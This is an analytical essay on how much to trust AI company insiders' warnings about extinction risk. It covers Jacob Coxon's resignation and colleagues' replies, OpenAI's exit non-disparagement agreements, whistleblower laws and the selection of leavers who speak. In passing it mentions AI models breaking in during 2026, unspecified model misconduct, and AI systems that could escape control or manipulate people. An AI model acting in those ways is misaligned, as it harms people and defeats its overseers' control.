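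### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a thread on X. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here", and Samuel Marks, another current employee, called the thread "very worth reading". Their posts differ on some points, though news reports tended to treat the three as making one claim.

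| Question | Coxon | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI developers think AI could kill everyone? | Yes, by the end of the decade | Yes | Yes, or do something similarly bad, within a few years |
| How likely is it? | "Gambling with our lives" | Over 10% within a decade, as a personal estimate | "Could happen" |
| Can anyone control a superintelligent AI? | Safety work falls short under the pressure to race | Anthropic has no plan yet and is not clearly on track for one | Current methods only nudge AI towards better behaviour |
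| Do the companies act responsibly? | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does | Anthropic "is trying its best" | Commercial incentives and fear of worse rivals keep them going |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger soon added that the danger lay in future systems, and pointed to a company report that rates the risk from present models as low. Gold and colleagues wrongly gave Hubinger's estimate as under 10%, so readers may have seen the wrong figure.

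Hubinger's estimate is a good deal more alarming than the similar 10% that the typical machine learning researcher gave in 2022 for humans losing control of advanced AI, because that survey question didn't have Hubinger's ten-year limit.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). He gave up those shares by leaving, so a rise in Anthropic's value would not enrich him. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so a public panic about AI could cost him money.

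It is harder to say what the people who replied were risking. Hubinger's estimate begins at the bottom of the range Amodei had already given publicly, so it did not put him at odds with his chief executive. His admission that there was no plan was more awkward, because he leads the team that works on the problem and his employer was about to sell shares. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic pause the offering pending an investigation of Coxon's claims. On the other hand, a research leader who says a problem is unsolved is also making a case for a bigger research budget.

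### What their agreement supports

Someone who leaves a company in protest has reason to make it sound worse, if only to justify leaving, while someone who stays has reason to make it sound better. Neither motive easily explains a statement that both will make. Coxon had also spent only four months at Anthropic, which is not long to learn what colleagues privately think, and the people who replied knew those colleagues better.

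Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that AI risk researchers at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. Coxon would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, since a frightened person may assume that others share the fear. His statement alone should raise the listener's estimate to 75%. Current employees would rarely agree in public, say with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false, since colleagues could contradict a false claim. Their agreement should raise the estimate to about 97%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the exchange should leave little doubt that the fear is sincere. The exchange also weakens the claim that the warnings are marketing, at least for researchers.

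The exchange is much weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Staff who believe in the danger will say so whether or not they are right. Suppose they would hold this belief with probability 0.9 if the true chance of extinction within a decade were over 10%, and with probability 0.7 if it were lower, because people who already believed it were keener to join. A listener who was 20% confident that the chance is over 10% should then become only about 24% confident. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that a subjective probability of an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who takes the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously, knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

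The replies did not support Coxon's charge of irresponsibility either. Hubinger defended Anthropic's effort, and Marks described the pressures on the companies without judging them. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and the journalist Ian Krietzberg said that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. The critics were right that there was no proof of wrongdoing, but Coxon's case against the companies rests on the effects of racing, not on private information.

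The size of a warning's audience is not evidence that the warning is true. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public anger about data centres and to cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others already seem to hold it. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

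### Who goes to work at an AI company

Agreement among an AI company's staff is weaker evidence than it would be if the company hired engineers at random. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's founders reasoned in 2021 that powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful companies built it, so careful companies should stay at the frontier. That argument appeals to people who think AI is momentous and dangerous but worth building. People who think AI is ordinary software have less reason to care about the argument, and people who think building AI is indefensible do not apply for jobs there.

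Suppose an AI company could hire from a pool of 1,000 engineers. Of these, 400 think AI is ordinary software, 400 think it is dangerous but worth building with care, and 200 think nobody should build it. If 5% of the first group, 30% of the second and 1% of the third join, the company has 142 employees, and 120 of them (85%) hold the second view, compared with 40% of the original pool. The near-consensus inside the company would then be a result of who joined, and would not be evidence about whether the view is right.

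Staff also influence one another after they join. AI safety researchers at different companies often know each other, read the same essays and sign the same letters. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are all on the July list, so they had already taken a public position together before their exchange in September.

Selection in who joins AI companies explains the opinions staff arrived with better than it explains later changes of mind. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had worked on measuring AI capabilities for three years, wrote beside his signature that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist with a decade in the field, said she was surprised every few months even though she constantly revised her predictions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked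 and concerned" over months of conversations.

Hiring alone can't produce that trend, but fear spreading among colleagues could contribute to it. The surprise is good evidence that AI has improved faster than well-informed people expected. It also gives some reason to doubt their forecasts, because a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. It is weak evidence about extinction, which depends on what people do with the technology as well as how quickly it improves.

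According to Marks, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." At NASA, managers were far more confident than engineers, and Exxon's chief executives publicly doubted their own scientists' projections. If Marks is right, AI companies reverse that pattern, and listeners have less reason to assume that the companies' leaders are playing down the risks.

Nobody has published a survey that could test the remark. It would need anonymous extinction estimates from staff at all levels of a frontier AI company, compared by rank. The 2022 survey covered machine learning researchers in general, and the Pew survey measured confidence in companies' conduct. The July letter fits what Marks wrote, since well-known leaders signed at a higher rate than other staff. But the organisers had more reason to seek out famous names, and leaders had less to fear from signing.

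Even a survey that confirmed Marks's remark would need careful reading. Senior staff may worry more because they see unreleased models and internal plans, which would be a reason to trust their concern. The earliest recruits, who now hold the senior jobs, may also have been the most worried when they arrived. Asking people what they thought when they joined would help separate these explanations, though memory is unreliable. It also matters who runs the survey. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey, raises the possibility that respondents shaded their answers because they knew its author worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high.

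### If they believe it, why do they stay?

Many readers doubted the warnings because the people who gave them went back to work. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport accused Anthropic's staff of announcing that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He does not think they are lying, but suspects that many AI leaders and their employees hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, they are sincere, but their sincerity is no reason to believe the warnings, because their belief did not come from evidence.

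Newport also argues that the companies could remove most of the danger by giving up one narrow product, AI agents that have hacking tools and run unsupervised for days. He thinks this would cost them almost no revenue, but he gives no figures.

Marks had already answered part of the accusation. He wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", which is hard to reconcile with having no interest in stopping. He says companies continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. Marks says he works on safety research at Anthropic hoping to make extinction less likely.

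An employee can fear AI and keep working at an AI company without contradiction. They might think, for example, that the chance of extinction is 10% if Anthropic stays at the frontier and 12% if it drops out, in which case resigning would not make them any safer. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether working at the company reduces it.

Staying is therefore only weak evidence of insincerity, and its strength depends on the job. A safety researcher who truly feared extinction might well stay. Staying is harder to reconcile with that fear for someone whose work makes models more powerful, as Coxon's did, and hardest for a chief executive who sets the pace of development.

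But the belief that rivals would be worse is convenient, unlike the fear of extinction. It lets employees keep their salary, shares and interesting work with a clear conscience, so they would be likely to hold it even if it were false. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Staff at every company can give the same reason, though at most one company can be the most careful. A careful company may even increase the danger if its presence makes the others go faster. Listeners should give employees' word much less weight on whether rivals would be worse than on whether they themselves are afraid.

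In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, so a short halt was possible without an international agreement. But Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

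## How much did exit agreements keep former staff from saying?

Until May 2024, many former OpenAI staff had promised never to criticise the company or mention that promise. Without such promises, a listener might expect former staff to speak more freely than the current staff who signed the July letter, because they no longer have a manager to please. Outsiders who noticed how few former OpenAI staff complained could easily have concluded that there was little to complain about.

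### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Staff at AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, promising not to reveal internal information, whether or not it is critical of the company. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even using public facts. OpenAI put one in the papers it gave departing staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice back to at least 2017 and reproduces the main clauses. Those who signed promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and to make no disparaging statement "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke the agreement would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

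From 2019, the exit papers also put people's pay at risk. OpenAI staff earn much of their pay as equity, and a separation letter that later leaked told leavers to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep the equity they had already vested. Some had only seven days to decide, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee found a lawyer and refused to sign, the company told him he could not take part in the occasional sales where staff could sell their shares. OpenAI was a private company, so he might have kept his shares but had no way to sell them.

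The LessWrong post estimated, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. The list included the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart, but the post could not confirm that either had signed. According to the post, one clause forbade anything that might make OpenAI less valuable, which could include regulating it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, thought the clause was meant only to stop leavers from stealing the company's business relationships, and the post acknowledged that he might be right. Another commenter pointed out that officials at bodies like the safety institutes avoid criticising companies anyway, to look impartial.

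### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, now better known for his forecasts of AI progress, joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned two years later because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities, and he refused to sign the exit papers. Refusing put his equity at risk, which TIME valued at about $2 million and Kokotajlo estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

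Risking that much is strong evidence that Kokotajlo's distrust was sincere, but weaker evidence that he knew of something in particular. He wrote at the time that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he signed on joining also still applied.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) saw the exit agreement and made its terms public on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Whistleblower Network News repeats Piper's example that a former employee might break the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor. On 14 May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, had left. Leike's first message was "I resigned," but on 17 May he added that the company had shifted away from a safety-focused culture, so the exit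 agreements did not silence everyone.

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it and that he had been unaware of it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*).

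Within days, leaked documents cast doubt on the second part of that reply. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' vested equity. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and his declaration was part of a brief by twelve former staff in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the accusation helped both his employer and Musk. The signed papers are better evidence than Markov's accusation, but they don't prove what Altman knew, because he could have signed them without reading every clause.

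On 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). A mutual provision also stops the company from criticising the person who left. One former employee guessed that the exception mainly covered the people who left to found Anthropic. If so, some of the people best able to compare the two companies may still be bound by a promise not to criticise OpenAI.

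By about the start of June, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them, though the true number was probably much higher. One person who had worked there in 2017 received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. That person asked the company for permission before telling anyone.

### What ten silent leavers are worth

A listener can use Bayes' rule to learn from former employees' silence as well as from what they say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that ten people who would know about it have left. Each independently has a 20% chance of speaking publicly if there is a problem and a 1% chance if there is none.

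If nobody speaks, the likelihood ratio of their silence is:

0.80¹⁰ ÷ 0.99¹⁰ = 0.107 ÷ 0.904 ≈ 0.12

The listener's odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:76, a probability of 1.3%. If exit agreements make each person a tenth as likely to speak, whether or not there is a problem, the ratio becomes 0.98¹⁰ ÷ 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.83, and the listener's probability should fall only from 10% to 8.4%. The table adds a middle case and shows what the probability should be if exactly one of the ten speaks.

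| Effect of exit agreements | Chance each person speaks if there is a problem | Chance each person speaks if there is none | Listener's estimate if all ten are silent | Listener's estimate if exactly one speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.3% | 25% |
| Halve the chance of speaking | 0.10 | 0.005 | 3.9% | 47% |
| Cut it to a tenth | 0.02 | 0.001 | 8.4% | 65% |

The ban on mentioning the agreement did further harm, because people who didn't know about the agreements couldn't allow for them. They would have lowered their estimate to 1.3% instead of 8.4% and felt far too safe.

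A lone warning also deserves more weight when exit agreements are keeping others quiet. If one former employee in ten warns of a risk, the silence of the other nine is much weaker evidence against the warning than it would be if they were all free to speak. A listener who knew the terms in early 2024 should therefore have discounted Kokotajlo's warning only a little for the small number of former colleagues who joined him.

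The calculation assumes that the ten people decide separately, but former colleagues often talk to one another. If all ten would speak or stay silent together, their silence would be only as much evidence as one person's, and the listener should lower their estimate only from 10% to 8.2%, even without any agreements.

### What former staff say held them back

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause probably had a smaller effect than a tenfold cut for at least some leavers. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, had signed the papers and described the experience in a comment on the LessWrong post. Barnes had no OpenAI shares left, having sold them all the year before to avoid a conflict of interest, and did not recall ever weighing the risk of a financial penalty. Signing probably still had some effect, because Barnes wanted to be known to companies as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted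 with confidential information.

Barnes thought other pressures did more than non-disparagement clauses to prevent criticism. Confidentiality agreements already forbid any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. Companies can also apply informal pressure, such as becoming less keen to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

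This is one person's account, and Barnes had no shares left to lose, but other former staff still have some. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up shares were "this huge proportion of my net worth" and that he worried about what would happen to them. Anyone in that position has a reason to avoid annoying the company that decides when they can sell, though Ho was not talking about criticising OpenAI. People who felt most constrained were also the least likely to leave a comment about it.

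The friendships could matter especially at OpenAI. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of staff threatened to quit unless he returned, so a critic of his leadership was probably in a small minority among former colleagues. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the staff's equity stood to be worth millions if the company carried on like an ordinary start-up.

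*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024 by thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is better evidence that confidentiality mattered more than the ban on criticism. Twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from that ban, the signatories still complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

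The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. They should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets are protected. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should use it first.

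The third and fourth principles go well beyond what OpenAI had conceded in May. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders explains why the signatories wanted them. He distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from confidential information, which can mean anything that is not public. If managers openly tell staff that they do not care whether their AI makes fair decisions, repeating this outside would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but it could still break a confidentiality agreement. Saunders adds that praise from employees "rings hollow" if praise is all they can offer in public. Such praise is equally likely whether or not the company deserves it (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence either way.

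The letter describes no particular incident. The signatories may have had little to reveal, or they may not have found a lawful way to reveal what they knew. The second explanation gained some support in July, when The Washington Post quoted several employees saying that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety protocols to launch its GPT-4o model in May. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) cited that report when he wrote to Altman on 1 August. Employees therefore had at least one specific complaint, although rushed testing is much less serious than a hidden catastrophe.

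On 1 July, anonymous staff whistleblowers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law, according to AP (2024). They asked it to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns to regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations, whatever an employee has signed. These rules would not protect someone who simply thought a model dangerous, but they could protect someone who knew that a company had misled investors about the danger. Grassley asked Altman how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had permitted each disclosure.

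### The companies' terms since 2024

Anthropic used similar clauses on a smaller scale. In 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, and someone who refuses to sign loses a payment they have not yet earned. OpenAI threatened shares that people had already earned, which made refusing to sign much harder.

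McCandlish also described some of the old agreements as "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying it had offered such confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. The company would still honour mutual agreements. Anthropic acknowledged the agreements only after a critic raised the matter on LessWrong, and it described them more favourably than their terms warranted, much as it later did with its models' misconduct.

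Meta, another frontier AI company, has enforced such a clause against a former executive. In March 2025 an arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her critical book about the company, because of a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites press reports that she then faced bankruptcy. Her book was not mainly about AI, but the case gives reason to doubt Barnes's assumption that a company would never sue over reasonable criticism.

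The Future of Life Institute also graded companies' whistleblowing policies in November 2025. It gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for making its policy easy to find and 3 for the range of people it covers, which ought to include former staff. Anthropic scored 0 for making its policy easy to find and 10 for the range of people covered. On overall quality, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored a little under 5, while Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. *AI Companies*, a table by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, lists OpenAI as the only one of six developers to have published its full policy, and lists none as reporting what its whistleblowing system achieves. By the end of 2025 Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

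Most people who have left OpenAI or Anthropic can now say that the company is reckless, so their silence on that question is mildly reassuring and means more than it did in early 2024. They still cannot freely describe an internal test that went badly, so their silence about such tests is still weak evidence that none did. Jacob Coxon, for example, criticised both companies but disclosed nothing confidential.

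### What the law protects

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. California has since passed SB 53, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Both concern catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from causes such as biological weapons or an AI system that escapes control. The table is based mainly on a summary by METR (2026) and, for the federal proposal, on the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

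| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing risk | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues with authority over risk |
| California's general labour law | In force | All employees in the state | A breach of SB 53 or any other law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
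| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Much the same as SB 53 | State and federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, supervisors |
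| EU Whistleblowing Directive | In force | Current and former workers | Breaches of EU law, including its AI Act | The employer or authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |

SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only from people whose job involves managing risk. That part of the act does not cover an engineer who trains models and sees a danger but no breach of the law. Both state laws also ban contracts that would suppress the reports they protect, so a company could no longer use an exit agreement to stop those reports.

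The federal bill would cover more people, explicitly including former employees, and no contract could waive its protections. Someone who lost a job for reporting could win it back with double the lost pay. The bill would also make retaliation easier to prove by borrowing a standard that requires the employee to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

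In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues will draw their own conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissal may keep other staff quiet even if OpenAI's account is true.

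Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter's *S. 1792*), despite a letter of support from 22 groups. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand and pass the pending proposals.

Employees whose contracts fall under EU law can report breaches of the AI Act through an online tool run by the European AI Office. The office gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Developers who signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have also promised not to retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

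Under these rules, information goes mostly to officials, who may never publish it. The rules may help a regulator learn of a failed safety test without helping a newspaper reader interpret a former employee's silence. They also don't cover the kind of warning that has attracted the most attention. A researcher who posts online that AI could kill everyone within a decade has not reported a specific danger or a breach of the law, and has not gone to an official. When Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon's warning while employed at Anthropic, they were relying mainly on their employer's tolerance. Illinois may go slightly further from January, because one clause in its law bars retaliation for disclosing a violation of the act and doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. METR thinks this could protect someone who goes to the press, but only if they are reporting a violation.

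## Are the people who leave and warn typical of those who worked there?

Even if no contract or law kept former staff quiet, those who warn in public would be an unusual group. People who leave an AI company may hold different opinions from those who stay, and most people who leave never say publicly why.

### A company of a thousand people

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff are alarmed, meaning they think it is running serious risks. Over a year, 20% of the alarmed staff leave, which is 40 people, and so do 10% of the others, which is 80. A third of the leavers are therefore alarmed, compared with a fifth of the staff. Suppose also that 25% of the alarmed leavers speak publicly but only 1% of the others do, because people who left happily for a better job have little reason to. The public will then hear from ten alarmed leavers and, on average, 0.8 others, so about 93% of the leavers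 it hears from will be alarmed.

The table repeats the calculation for companies with fewer and more alarmed staff, using the same invented rates.

| Alarmed staff out of 1,000 | Alarmed leavers | Other leavers | Public warnings | Alarmed share of public voices | Alarmed share of remaining staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 95 | 2.5 | 72% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 93% | 18% |
| 500 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 98% | 47% |

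The fact that nearly every former employee in the news is alarmed reveals very little about the staff, since most of those in the news would be alarmed even at a company where only one person in twenty was worried. The number of warnings is more informative, but only if the reader knows how likely alarmed leavers are to speak. Assuming one in five alarmed employees leaves, ten warnings would fit 50 alarmed employees if every alarmed leaver spoke, 200 if a quarter did, and 500 if a tenth did.

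Departures also change the mix of opinions among the staff who remain. In the middle row, the alarmed share of remaining staff falls from 20% to 18% in a year. After five years at the same rates, with no recruitment and nobody changing their mind, it would be 12%. An executive who then cited how few long-serving staff were alarmed would be relying on a figure that resignations had helped to lower. Social pressure may also reduce alarm among those who stay. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, as saying that what staff consider reasonable is "shaped by what the majority thinks" and by their incentives.

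### Why people leave instead of arguing

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty delays exit and gives voice more time to work. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its most forceful critics. When Nigeria's railways deteriorated, for example, the customers most bothered by the service switched to lorries.

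Some of the best-known people to leave had first raised their concerns internally. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage explains that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about the company's gaps, and expected to be more effective from outside. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). A resignation after a long disagreement is better evidence of a lasting problem than one after a single bad week, though outsiders usually have only the leaver's word that the disagreement took place.

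Geoffrey Hinton retired from Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that he had not spoken out during a decade in a position of power there, even after the company ousted her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020 (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Google had also forced Mitchell out, so she had a grievance. Her complaint shows that a senior person's silence inside a company may tell outsiders little about what that person will say later, but it does not show that Hinton's fears were wrong.

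Hirschman also discussed organisations whose output affects everybody, members or not. Leaving one doesn't free a person from the harm, so a leaver has a reason to go on fighting from outside. People may also stay longer than they otherwise would, since they can't escape the harm by leaving and fear that things would get worse without them. Samuel Marks stays at Anthropic for a reason of this kind, the hope of making extinction less likely.

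Alarmed staff might therefore leave less often than their colleagues. If only 5% of the alarmed staff left in a year, the company in the example would lose 10 alarmed people and 80 others, so 11% of the leavers would be alarmed, compared with 20% of all staff. Yet about 76% of the public voices would still be alarmed. In this example, the decision to speak distorts the public impression of staff opinion much more than the decision to leave.

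### How many left, and how many spoke

No AI company has published a count of its staff who are alarmed about AI risk. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits and 67% of OpenAI's were still there after two years, which works out to roughly 11% and 18% leaving each year. These figures make the leaving rates in the example plausible, but they don't include separate rates for alarmed staff and everyone else.

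The most useful count of safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work), and that about 16 remained. Nearly half had left within months, much faster than ordinary turnover. Kokotajlo had left that April and was presumably relying on friends who stayed, but OpenAI's reply, as Goldman reports it, did not dispute the number.

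At least three people who left OpenAI's safety work that year criticised the company publicly: Kokotajlo, Leike and William Saunders. If all three belong to the missing 14, about a fifth of that group spoke out. Others may have held back because of the exit agreements that OpenAI enforced until May.

Kokotajlo suspected that the others who left shared his view that the company was not ready for what it was building. Their reasons were probably more varied, even among those easily counted as part of an exodus. John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic and said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, and by January 2025 had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, according to Fortune (2025). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Openness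 on OpenAI* that his two-year stint on the Superalignment team was already due to end.

Companies decide who some of the leavers are. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three alignment and safety researchers, and a spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, replied that the public needed to know what kind of information could justify dismissal. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes both. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company's explanation is right. If it is, the dismissals are not evidence of its attitude to risk. If the company was using a rule to remove critics, the remaining staff will look more contented than they would have otherwise.

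### What the loud leavers claimed

The best-known departures differ in how much the speaker gave up and in how far anyone can check the claim.

| Person | Left | Main claim | What leaving cost | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Machines may outsmart and manipulate people; a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe | Little, since he was 75 and retiring | Lectures and interviews |
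| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Leadership of a team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power | Similar work at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | The world faces several connected crises | A senior safety post | Poetry and a return to the UK |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising will lead ChatGPT to exploit what users confide | A research post | A fellowship at Harvard |
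| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Trial and error is too risky a method for stronger AI | A post he had held for three and a half years | An essay in The Atlantic, then interviews |

Sharma had the least to gain. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* quotes a letter in which he wrote of wanting to "become invisible", which suggests he wasn't looking for an audience. His sincerity is therefore easy to accept, but he gave listeners little to act on. His claim that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" could apply to almost any employer.

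Hitzig made a narrower argument in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She does not object to advertising itself, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its published rules. She worried that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with strong reasons to override those rules. Readers can test that forecast by watching the ads. Hitzig supported it mainly with the history of Facebook, and she relied on press reports for the claim that OpenAI already tries to maximise daily use. An outsider could have made most of her argument, so her two years at the company add less to its strength than the headlines suggested.

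Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought that domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got", but said she had "deep respect" for Sam Altman and the team, according to Michigan Public (2026). Robinson likewise described his former colleagues as people who "try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Such praise makes resentment a less likely motive, though it also helps preserve friendships and job references.

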